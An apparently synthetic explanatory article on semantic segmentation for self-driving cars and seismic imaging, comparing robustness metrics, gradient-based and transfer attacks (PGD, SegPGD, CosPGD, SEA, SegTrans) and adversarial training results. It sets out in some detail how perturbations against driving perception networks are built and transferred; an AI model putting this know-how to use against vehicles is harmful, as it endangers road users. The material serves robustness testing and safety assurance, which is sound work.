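# Semantic segmentation in autonomous driving and geological sensing: adversarial robustness and safety assurance

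## Semantic segmentation in cars and geology, and the robustness gap

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a model assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a street, the classes might be road, pavement, car and pedestrian. In a seismic image, which geophysicists compute from the echoes of sound waves sent into the ground, they might be salt, fault and everything else. The output is a label map the same size as the image, with a class in place of each pixel's colour.

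Neural networks now perform semantic segmentation well enough for developers to build them into cars and geological exploration software. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bar, Lohdefink and colleagues describe almost imperceptible changes to a camera image that can badly deceive such a network. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When assessing safety, it is hard to decide how much a failure that somebody had to search for should count against a model that does well on ordinary images.

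### From pixels to labels

A street image of 2048 × 1024 pixels reaches the network as about 6.3 million numbers, three colour values for each of 2.1 million pixels. Layers of learned filters combine each pixel with its surroundings, because the colour of one pixel is poor evidence of whether it belongs to a coat or a wall. The network then outputs one score per class for every pixel. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, write this as a function that takes an image and a pixel position (i, j) and returns a vector (v₁, …, v_K), where K is the number of classes. The pixel's label is the class with the highest value (the argmax).

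Suppose the scores at one pixel are 4.1 for road, 3.9 for pavement and 0.7 for pedestrian. The pixel is labelled road, and the finished map does not show that pavement scored almost as high. A change to the input that lowers the road score and raises the pavement score by just over 0.1 each is enough to change the label to pavement. Training usually treats each pixel as a separate classification problem and adjusts the filters so that the correct class tends to score highest, but it does not remove such near-ties.

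### Who acts on the maps

In a car, label maps mark the drivable space, the edge of the road, the lanes and the people near them. Planning software acts directly on these maps. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, report that Tesla's driving system runs at 36 cycles per second, which gives it a new view of its surroundings every 27.7 milliseconds. At 50 km/h a car covers just under 40 centimetres in that time, so a label that is wrong for one cycle usually does little harm. If the label stays wrong for a second, the car travels 14 metres, and if the system has missed a pedestrian, that person may be killed. The opposite error, labelling a shadow as a pedestrian, can make the car brake hard for no reason in front of following traffic. In the systems that carmakers sell to private owners, a supervising driver is supposed to catch both errors.

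Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding*, list oil and gas exploration, the assessment of carbon dioxide storage sites, and geological hazard monitoring among the uses of seismic interpretation. This work is less urgent than driving, and a specialist normally has weeks or months to review the result before anyone drills. But later steps depend on the map of faults and rock layers, and Dou and colleagues point out that it often sets the upper limit on how reliable those steps can be. An error in the map can lead to a dry well or a storage site with an unmapped leak path. Landslide and terrain maps, which analysts make from aerial and satellite images, fall between driving and seismic interpretation in urgency. A rescue team may want one within hours of an earthquake, while a planning office may want one within the year. If the map misses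 a landslide scar, a road may stay open below a slope that has already moved once.

Geological interpretation is slower than driving, but the extra time is of limited help because geologists often have little to check a map against, short of drilling. A person can see where the pedestrian is in a street photograph, whereas experienced interpreters struggle to agree on the same block of seismic data. This may be why Dou and colleagues judge that only fault mapping has come close to stable, large-scale use.

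### How much segmentation is left in production cars

The classical driving system was a chain of modules. The first, which included segmentation, found the road and the objects on it, the second predicted where the objects would go, and the third planned a path. Manufacturers have since moved towards end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into steering and acceleration, though some have moved much further than others.

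In 2022 Tesla presented an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts which of them are filled. 42HOW's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (2022) gives two reasons for this approach. A flat map of drivable area has no height, so it misses overhanging obstacles, and a detector with a fixed list of object types has no category for an object that is not on the list. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) describes a version in which each cell also carries a semantic label, so the grid amounts to segmentation in three dimensions. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, says in his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that one network now goes from pixels to the next action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. He says that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", but the same network can still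 produce occupancy, object classes and road boundaries, which engineers use to train and debug it.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its system end to end but keeps more of the older structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also outputs objects, semantic attributes and a road graph, partly so that a separate onboard layer can check each proposed path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a fast module that splits the scene into dozens of objects, including the road surface, and whose output engineers can test separately. Waymo gave few details of how the module represents those objects, so it is unclear whether it labels individual pixels.

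Waymo has since argued for this design in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), saying that a pure end-to-end network risks failures nobody can explain and that an independent check on its plans is essential. The argument deserves weight because Waymo has the most driverless experience, but it also serves the company's interests. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start, and that faster progress in AI could still prove its rivals right. Some developers combine the two approaches. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an NVIDIA design for Mercedes-Benz in which an end-to-end model drives and a conventional rule-based system takes over when confidence drops.

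The clearest evidence that explicit pixel labelling is used in large numbers of vehicles comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips. Mobileye's *Compound AI* reports that its EyeQ6 High chip runs pixel-labelling networks at more than 1,000 frames per second, and Mobileye (2026) estimates that it will deliver over 19 million hands-free highway systems built on that chip. Safe Car News also reported improved pixel segmentation on the cheaper EyeQ6 Lite. These are company figures, the 19 million is a forecast, and a speed rating does not show how much the driving depends on the label maps. Still, a firm has little reason to quote the speed of a function it has dropped. The modular approach also persists off the road. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) recommends that construction vehicles running the Autoware driving software keep separate modules for now and move to end-to-end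 models once sites have collected enough data.

A test of a segmentation network is therefore directly relevant to driver-assistance chips and modular systems, but only indirectly relevant to Tesla. In Tesla's system, segmentation is a side output, and the car could steer well when that output is wrong or steer into something when it is right. A tester would have to attack the steering itself.

### Scores, and a pedestrian of 4,000 pixels

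The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly. It gives the most weight to the most common classes. Dou and colleagues report that faults often fill less than 2% of a seismic volume. A model that never marks a fault can therefore score above 98% on such a volume.

Intersection over union, or IoU, corrects for this. For one class it is

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

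where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, FP those it gives to the class wrongly, and FN those of the class that it misses. The mean over classes is mIoU. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, explain that the usual practice is to add up the three counts over the whole test set before dividing, and that large objects then swamp small ones. The imbalance can be extreme. In Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs, the front wheel of one car covers about 600,000 pixels and the whole of another car about 1,000. Image-wise mIoU avoids some of the problem: it computes mIoU for each image separately, over the classes present there, and then averages across images.

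A hypothetical 2048 × 1024 street image with ten classes shows the difference. Its one pedestrian covers 4,000 pixels, or 0.19% of the image, and the road covers 800,000. The model labels the whole pedestrian as road and every other pixel correctly. The full test set has 5 million pedestrian pixels, and the model finds all of them except these 4,000.

| Score | Value with the pedestrian missed |
|---|---|
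| Pixel accuracy, this image | 99.81% |
| Pedestrian IoU, whole test set | 99.92% |
| Road IoU, this image | 99.50% |
| Pedestrian IoU, this image | 0% |
| mIoU, this image | 89.95% |

The first two figures are high even though the person is missing from the output. Only the scores for the single image reflect the error, and even they can easily mislead. If the network correctly labels a second pedestrian of 60,000 pixels close to the camera, pedestrian IoU for the image rises from zero to 94% with the first person still missing. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a score for each separate object, where the data allow it, and a score for the worst images alone. On the PASCAL Context dataset, the networks they trained reached between 46% and 60% on a variant of image-wise mIoU, but all scored zero on the hardest 1% of images for each class.

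None of these scores depends on where in the image the errors lie, so a drop in mIoU can be harmless, and a model that keeps nearly all of its mIoU can still be dangerous. Cheng and colleagues compare three images with five wrong pixels each. Scattered errors matter least, a cluster matters more, and a cluster in the car's upcoming path matters most. With the camera in their example, a pixel covers less than a centimetre at 50 metres, and errors along an object's outline are tolerable if the planner keeps a margin around it. Their check slides a square window over the image and reports a hazard wherever the share of wrong pixels exceeds a threshold. For example, 8 wrong pixels in a 25-pixel window give a share of 0.32, which fails a limit of 0.2.

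### Perturbations, budgets and the gap

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the model err. The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows one step up or down, the smallest change the format can hold. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's parameters to calculate which changes do the most damage. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the second approach.

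The robustness gap is the difference between a model's score on clean images and its score under the worst perturbation found within a stated budget. A model with an mIoU of 80% on clean images and 15% under attack at 1/255 has a gap of 65 points at that budget. Testers can rarely prove that no worse perturbation exists, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap. A small measured gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack was weak. The gap also misses any failure that the underlying score misses. For example, an attack that erases only the pedestrian in the example above produces almost no gap in pixel accuracy.

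Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as a new city, a dirty lens or a survey shot with different equipment. It can be as damaging as an adversarial perturbation, although nobody chooses it to cause errors and there is no set limit on its size. According to Dou and colleagues, most seismic models need retraining on local data to reach acceptable accuracy in a new area.

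### Why test against an adversary

One reason to test robustness is that someone may deliberately attack the system. Yan and Yin give the example of an altered traffic sign that misleads a car's decisions, and they list lane segmentation, vehicle detection and laser-based perception among the tasks at risk. The seriousness of the threat depends on the attack. Someone who can rewrite the pixels inside a car's computer probably has simpler ways to cause a crash, but a printed pattern left by the roadside needs no access to the car. In geology, a plausible attacker is harder to identify. A seller could conceivably doctor survey data before an auction, but the case for testing seismic models has to rest mainly on other reasons.

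A worst-case search can find a small perturbation that changes a model's output far more than random noise of the same size, and this is true even without an attacker. For a small perturbation, the change in a class score is roughly the sum, over all input values, of each value's change times the score's sensitivity to it. Under random noise, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the number of values. If a search chooses the sign of each change so that all the terms add up, the sum grows in proportion to the number of values. For 6.3 million equally sensitive values, the chosen perturbation changes the score about 2,500 times as much as typical random noise of the same size. Real networks are not linear and their sensitivities are far from equal, so the true ratio is probably lower. Still, this difference explains how a model can pass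 any number of tests with random noise and fail on a change that no one can see.

A serious objection to this is that natural conditions are not adversarial. Fog, low sun and an unfamiliar basin alter millions of pixels at once, often by far more than 1/255, but no one has tuned them against the model. Cheng and colleagues therefore separate robustness to bounded pixel changes from robustness to natural changes such as weather. A model might work for years without meeting a harmful perturbation even if its gap is very large, or fail in its first heavy rain even if the gap is small.

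The usual reply is that a large robustness gap shows that a model's labels depend on patterns no person would rely on, and that these patterns may also fail without an attack. It is plausible that the two kinds of failure go together, but this is a conjecture that the definitions cannot settle. The robotaxi recalls of 2026 and the trouble seismic models have on unfamiliar surveys are better evidence of failure without an attack, because nobody caused those failures deliberately.

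## Pixel-level attacks on street-scene models

Researchers who attack driving models often work with Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from car-mounted cameras in 50 cities, with labels for 19 classes such as road, rider and traffic sign. Many of them attack the same network, PSPNet, which combines information from several scales of the image before labeling each pixel. Their results show how the mIoU of a Cityscapes model under attack changed as the attacks improved.

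In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) carried out what they believed to be the first rigorous evaluation of such attacks on segmentation models. They compared eight network designs on Cityscapes and on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs, and measured how much of its clean IoU each design kept under attack. On Pascal VOC the most robust was DeepLab v2, which processes each image at three resolutions, and they recommended it for safety-critical uses because of its "inherent robustness". According to Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, early work like this created the mistaken belief that segmentation models resist attack better than image classifiers do. The belief was natural because an attacker has to change only one label per image to fool a classifier, while a single perturbation has to change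 more than 500,000 pixel labels in a street image of 1024 × 512 pixels, the size that Arnab and colleagues used.

Their own figures gave the belief little support. When pixels changed by at most a quarter of a brightness level (0.25/255), every network lost at least 9% of its IoU. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 32/255, which is large enough to see, PSPNet kept only 2.5% of its Cityscapes score. On Cityscapes, at large budgets, one-step attacks did more damage than a many-step attack that could reach far more perturbations, which suggests that the many-step search was weak. It took only two steps at 1/255 and ten at 8/255, whereas later testers have used 100 or 300.

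### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y is the correct label map, and L is the loss, a number that rises as the network's output gets further from y. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The operation Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

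*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) limited the change in each pixel value to 8/255 and used a step of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. A value that starts at 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108, and it can reach either limit within four steps. Further steps correct the signs of the perturbation without making it larger, since the gradient changes as the image changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step, so it chooses every sign once, as if the network were linear.

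The table gives the mIoU that Gu and colleagues measured for two PSPNets on Cityscapes at 8/255. They trained one normally and the other adversarially, using some images perturbed with three-step PGD.

| Attack steps | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 73.98% | 71.28% |
| 1 | 43.76% | 57.50% |
| 10 | 0.96% | 28.79% |
| 20 | 0.61% | 17.30% |
| 40 | 0.42% | 9.29% |
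| 100 | 0.27% | 3.95% |

The normally trained network still looks partly usable after one attack step but has lost nearly all its performance after ten. The adversarially trained network degrades more slowly. A tester who stopped at ten steps would report a score of 29% for it, about seven times its score after 100 steps.

### Pixels that are already wrong

Early PGD attacks on segmentation models raised the usual training loss, cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. The network converts its class scores at each pixel into probabilities, and if the true class has probability p, the cross-entropy at that pixel is −log p. Raising the loss lowers p, but most of the gradient comes from pixels that are already mislabelled. The gradient on the true class's score has size 1 − p, so it is 0.1 for a confidently correct pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.9 for a pixel with p = 0.1, which is almost certainly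 wrong already. The mislabelled pixel therefore influences the shared perturbation nine times as strongly as the pixel the attacker still has to flip. This is not a problem in image classification, where the attack is over once the single label changes.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, SegPGD, multiplies each pixel's loss at every step by 1 − λ if the pixel is still classified correctly and by λ if it is already misclassified. The value of λ rises from 0 to almost one half at the last step, so misclassified pixels are ignored at first and count nearly as much as the others by the end. Ignoring them throughout works less well because some return to the correct label. Leaving them out also strengthens the single-step attack FGSM, which then reduced the mIoU of the normally trained PSPNet to 38.53% instead of 43.76%.

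CosPGD, from 2024, replaces the split with a continuous scale. Matyasko and colleagues describe each pixel's weight as proportional to the cosine similarity between the original and attacked outputs, which measures how closely the two sets of class scores point in the same direction. Pixels where the model remains confident get most of the weight.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) argued that testers should combine several attacks, and built a suite of three called SEA. One attack replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Its gradient approaches zero as the probability the model assigns to the correct class approaches zero, so thoroughly wrong pixels stop influencing the attack without having to be identified and removed.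 Another attack keeps cross-entropy but masks every mislabelled pixel. Masked pixels can flip back to the correct label, which may make the search oscillate.

The third attack in SEA aims to lower mIoU. An attacker cannot do this directly one image at a time, because mIoU is usually computed from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set. But the IoU of a class, TP / (TP + FN + FP), is at most TP / (TP + FN), the share of that class's pixels that the model finds. Pushing down this share for every class therefore forces mIoU down. Croce and colleagues do this by dividing each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images, so a pixel of a rare class counts far more than a pixel of road.

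Each of the three attacks runs for 300 steps, the first 90 at twice the perturbation budget, the next 90 at one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 at the budget itself. The attacks start with larger budgets because searches limited to the actual budget from the start sometimes got stuck. SEA then keeps the worst result for the model. On Pascal VOC and ADE20K, both collections of general photographs, it lowered mIoU by up to 10.3 points more than SegPGD and up to 20.9 points more than CosPGD.

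TsallisPGD returns to a single attack, with a weight that the attacker can tune. Matyasko and colleagues use the Tsallis cross-entropy, a generalisation of the ordinary kind whose gradient at each pixel is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). At q = 1 the weight is 1 everywhere and the attack is plain PGD. At q = −1 the weight is p², with these effects:

| True-class probability p | Cross-entropy gradient (1 − p) | Weight p² | Weighted gradient |
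|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.0098 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The pixel at 0.9 now has nine times the influence of the pixel at 0.1, so the emphasis has reversed. Pixels in the middle have the most influence, with the peak at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is two thirds for q = −1. Lowering q moves the peak towards the most confident pixels.

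No single q was best. On one Cityscapes model at 0.25/255, q = −2 gave the lowest pixel accuracy and q = 0 the lowest mIoU. Matyasko and colleagues therefore increased q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, so that it begins with the confident pixels and ends as ordinary PGD. They chose this schedule on separate images and did not change it afterwards.

Researchers differ on whether to attack confident pixels first. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. They argue that these pixels flip most easily and that the errors then spread to their neighbours. They report better results than SegPGD and CosPGD on Pascal VOC. Neither team tested its attack against the other's, so it is unclear which order works better.

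### What a quarter of a brightness level does

Matyasko and colleagues compared six attacks under the same conditions: 300 steps, one random starting point, an automatic step size and SEA's shrinking budget, with scores taken on the central crop of each image. They attacked a normally trained PSPNet and one trained with DDCAT, a form of adversarial training from 2021. These are the mIoU figures for Cityscapes:

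| Attack | Normal, 0.25/255 | Normal, 1/255 | DDCAT, 0.25/255 | DDCAT, 0.5/255 | DDCAT, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| PGD, plain cross-entropy | 12.9% | 1.0% | 34.9% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| SegPGD | 9.2% | 0.3% | 34.1% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| CosPGD | 5.8% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 6.5% | 0.1% | 32.4% | 14.3% | 1.8% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 5.0% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 13.9% | 1.6% |
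| TsallisPGD | 5.6% | 0.0% | 32.8% | 14.1% | 2.1% |

A perturbation of a quarter of a brightness level, about a thousandth of the range from black to white, lowers the normally trained network's score from 68.6% to about 5%. Its pixel accuracy falls from 95.3% to about 7%, little better than guessing at random among 19 classes. DDCAT clearly helps at this perturbation size, where the model keeps half of its score, but the benefit almost disappears at one full level.

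TsallisPGD is the strongest attack on average across all 21 combinations of dataset, model and budget in the study. On Cityscapes, however, it never achieves the lowest mIoU outright, and the older CosPGD lowers mIoU further against DDCAT at 1/255. Testing that model with plain cross-entropy alone would give a robustness gap of 58 points, compared with 63 for CosPGD. The 1.5% mIoU that remains under CosPGD is probably not the lowest an attack could reach. In a separate test, Matyasko and colleagues combined attacks with several fixed values of q and kept the worst outcome, which left 1.1%, compared with 7.2% for plain cross-entropy.

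A score under attack is thus only an upper bound on the model's worst-case score, and the weaker the attack, the looser the bound. A stronger attack might lower any score above zero. Results for DDCAT show how loose the bound can be. In 2022 Gu and colleagues attacked the published DDCAT version of PSPNet on Cityscapes with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, and the model still scored 12.97%. Four years later CosPGD reduced the score to 1.5% at an eighth of that budget. Every perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, so the true score at the larger budget cannot be higher, and most of the 12.97% probably reflected the weakness of the 2022 attack. The clean scores in the two tests differ (71.86% and 64.7%), so the teams did not evaluate the model in quite the same way, but this is unlikely to account for much of the discrepancy.

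An attack's strength also depends on how it is run. In Croce and colleagues' comparison, CosPGD left one adversarially trained Pascal VOC network with a score of 26.4% at 12/255, and SEA left it with 5.5%. Matyasko and colleagues later got 12.6% with CosPGD on what appears to be the same network. They used the automatic step size and the shrinking budget, which probably explain most of the improvement. A robustness figure means little unless the tester also reports the number of steps, the step size and the starting points, and shows that the score had stopped falling. Song and colleagues report their adversarially trained Cityscapes models after only 10 and 20 steps of PGD. Their most robust PSPNet scores 31.55% after 10 steps and 21.39% after 20. These figures can be used to compare training methods against a short attack, but the score was still falling fast when the test ended.

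Croce and colleagues found that running 500 steps instead of 300 added too little to justify the extra computation, which suggests that SEA's searches have mostly converged by 300. They also acknowledge that SEA can overestimate robustness when a defence relies on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network any more stable. Every attack in the table above follows the gradient, and SEA has no black-box attack to catch such a defence. Croce and colleagues think this is rarely a problem for adversarially trained models.

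### Attacks on a model the attacker cannot see

Carmakers do not publish their networks' parameters, so an outside attacker depends largely on perturbations that transfer from a substitute model. Early results suggested that this would not work. Arnab and colleagues found that perturbations from their strongest attack lost most of their effect on other networks and at other image scales. According to Gu and colleagues, such findings led researchers to regard segmentation models as inherently resistant to transferred attacks, until a 2021 paper from their own group showed otherwise.

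Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, attribute the poor transfer to two causes. First, a segmentation network uses an object's surroundings to correct its errors, as when a rider helps it recognise a motorcycle. Second, a perturbation tends to fit the image regions that the substitute model relies on, and another model relies on different ones. Their attack divides the image into 16 cells and makes five copies, each of which keeps one random rectangle per cell and blacks out the rest. It then sums the gradients from all five copies, which favours a perturbation that works without the full context.

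They tested it at 8/255 on a Cityscapes PSPNet with a clean mIoU of 60.58%. Perturbations that they had built on three other network designs removed 48 to 51 points, which left 10% to 12%. Plain PGD removed 16 to 20 points, and SegPGD and CosPGD did hardly any better. Reweighting pixels makes a large difference when the attacker can see the model, but it seems to add little when the perturbation has to carry over to another one. (*SegTrans* gives these results as "attack success rates", but they are points of mIoU lost and do not count successful attacks.)

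How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The figures above come from substitutes with a small backbone called MobileNet, while the target used the larger ResNet-50. When the substitutes also used ResNet-50, the target lost 58 to 59 points, which left it with about 2%. Substitutes with ResNet backbones removed only 33 to 40 of the 57 points of a PSPNet that used MobileNet. Keeping a model secret may therefore protect it less than expected if it uses a widely available backbone.

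The experiment probably makes SegTrans look stronger than it is. All the methods had the same limit of 8/255, but SegTrans used more of it. Song and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30.6 decibels for SegTrans and 38 for PGD, which means a typical change of 7.5 brightness levels per colour value for SegTrans and 3.2 for PGD. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the larger perturbation. Perturbation size doesn't explain all of it, though, because EBAD, an attack that uses several substitute models at once, removed 36 to 42 points and was no more visible than PGD.

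The models are also similar. Song and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the target but can build a substitute that closely resembles it. In their tests, both models label the same Cityscapes classes and presumably learned from the same photographs. An outsider's substitute would be less similar to a supplier's private model, which has its own classes and training data. The results show that keeping a research model secret is a weak defence when the attacker has a similar one, but how weak it is for a production system remains unknown.

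### Who controls the camera's digital input

All of these attacks directly alter the image the network receives. In a car, the attacker would need access to the data path between the camera and the network, for example through compromised camera software, and would also need the network's parameters or a good substitute model. Not having the correct label map is less of an obstacle, because the model's output on the clean image works well in its place.

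Time is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Song and colleagues ran their attacks, with ten steps by default, on a machine with two data-centre graphics processors. PGD processed just under three Cityscapes images per second, and SegTrans just over two. To keep up with Tesla's 36 cycles per second, these attacks would need to run more than ten times as fast, and a 300-step attack would need a speedup of several hundred times. The attacker could instead compute a universal perturbation once and add it to every frame. Gu and colleagues expect universal perturbations to be weaker than those made for a single image, because they must satisfy more constraints.

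Arnab and colleagues point out that a perturbation of 0.25/255 usually leaves the whole-number pixel values unchanged. If the attacked image then passes through an ordinary 8-bit file or video link, rounding erases the perturbation. The fall from 68.6% to 5% does measure how sensitive the network is, but an attacker could produce it only after the software has converted the image to fractional values. Perturbations of a full level (1/255) can survive rounding, and at that budget the normally trained network scores zero.

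Compression and blur also weaken attacks, but mainly those that don't account for them. Arnab and colleagues attacked DeepLab v2 on Pascal VOC at 8/255, which reduced its IoU to 15.5%. Passing the attacked images through JPEG compression of random strength raised the IoU to 47.7%, and a random blur raised it to 43.5%. When they averaged the attack's gradient over many random versions of the same processing, the IoU fell to 19.7% with compression and 18.4% with blur.

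An attacker with this much access could instead freeze the picture or send false commands to the brakes. Nobody in the car watches the camera feed, so the attacker has no obvious need to make the change invisible. One possible reason is that automatic checks might detect a frozen or blank picture but accept a perturbed frame. An attacker could also tamper, without time pressure, with recordings that a company collects for training or mapping. Both scenarios are conceivable, but neither seems likely enough to justify the amount of research on these attacks.

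Pixel-level attacks are easier to justify as a developer's own tests than as a model of an attacker outside the vehicle. The developer has the parameters, the correct labels and as much time as the search needs. Perturbations this small are useful for testing because a change of one brightness level cannot turn a pedestrian into road, so any label that flips from right to wrong is the model's error. An outside attacker has to alter the image through the camera lens while distance, angle and light keep changing. Arnab and colleagues judged this difficult because perturbations tuned to one kind of image transformation often failed under another.

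## Three defences: adversarial training, certificates and detection

A developer whose segmentation model fails under attack can retrain it on attacked images, switch to a model whose labels provably cannot change under perturbations up to a set size, or keep the model and add a detector that flags suspicious images. Most research has focused on retraining.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

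min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols x, y and L mean the same as in PGD, δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε, and E stands for the average over the training data. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short attack inside the training loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Perturb each image with a few steps of PGD against the current parameters.
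3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that loss, then return to step 1.

The training loop has to compute new perturbations after every adjustment because the model has changed. According to Croce and colleagues, an attack of k steps makes training take k + 1 times as much computation. Developers therefore keep the attack short, often three to seven steps, but a model can learn to withstand a short attack and still fail against the hundreds of steps used in a serious test.

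Two well-known adversarial training methods for segmentation are DDCAT (also written DDC-AT) and SegPGD-AT, which trains on SegPGD perturbations. Both use batches that are half attacked images and half clean ones. Their models scored nearly as well as normally trained ones on clean images and also appeared to resist attack. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) suspected that the attacks in earlier tests had been too weak, because robust image classifiers normally lose some accuracy on clean images.

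To check, they ran ten attacks on every image at 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. Four came from an early version of SEA, and two were their own. They also trained some models entirely on attacked images. These are their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes:

| Training | Attacked share of each batch | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked | Pixel accuracy, clean | Pixel accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
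| Normal | None | 66.3% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| DDCAT | Half | 63.9% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Half | 61.9% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD-AT | Half | 59.7% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD | All | 32.7% | 16.4% | 83.8% | 51.5% |
| SegPGD-AT | All | 31.2% | 20.3% | 83.3% | 69.8% |

At this budget of 8/255, the models trained on half-and-half batches are no more robust than the normally trained one. The same was true of a second network, DeepLabv3, and on Pascal VOC, where no half-and-half model classified more than about 0.5% of pixels correctly. The SegPGD-AT rows are for models that Halmosi and colleagues trained with the published code, because the original models were not public. The finding does not hold at every budget, since DDCAT keeps half of its Cityscapes score at 0.25/255.

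It is unclear why mixing fails so completely. Halmosi and colleagues did not try other proportions of clean and attacked images because of the computation required. Mixing cannot be the only cause of such failures, though, since Croce and colleagues also obtained a model with no robustness from a short training run with a two-step attack.

Training only on attacked images does make a model more robust, but it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. The SegPGD-AT model in the last row has a robustness gap of only 11 points, compared with 66 for the normal model, mainly because its clean mIoU is just 31%. Over 19 classes, a model would get that score if it labelled six classes perfectly and missed the other thirteen. As the SegPGD-AT model's pixel accuracy is still 83%, it probably handles road, buildings and other large classes well and loses many of the rare ones, even on clean images.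 The equivalent Pascal VOC model shows this more directly. Background makes up 74% of the pixels there, and on the remaining pixels the model is right only 38% of the time on clean images and 9% under attack.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues found a way to train a robust model with less computation. Developers normally start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then train the whole network for segmentation. PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training) instead takes its backbone from a classifier that others have already trained adversarially and made freely available. The rest of the training loop is the same as before, with every image attacked at 4/255.

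The table gives the mIoU of their Pascal VOC models under SEA. All of them combine a ConvNeXt-T backbone with the UPerNet segmentation design. The cost column is the number of passes through the training data (epochs) multiplied by k + 1, so ordinary training for 50 epochs would have a value of 50.

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
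| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of training, only a model with a robust backbone gains any robustness. With five steps, the robust backbone gives about the same result as an ordinary one for a sixth of the training compute. These compute figures exclude training the robust classifier itself, but this matters little to a developer who can download it. Normal training gives a clean mIoU of 77.2%, only two points higher than the five-step PIR-AT model.

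Other testers have since attacked this model, which makes it a good check on how well a robustness claim holds up:

| Test of the five-step PIR-AT model | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with plain cross-entropy (Matyasko and colleagues) | 45.8% | 23.2% |
| TsallisPGD (Matyasko and colleagues) | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Several fixed values of q combined (Matyasko and colleagues) | 36.3% | 7.3% |
| SEA (Croce and colleagues) | 34.6% | 5.5% |
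| Ten attacks combined (Halmosi and colleagues) | 32.8% | not tested |

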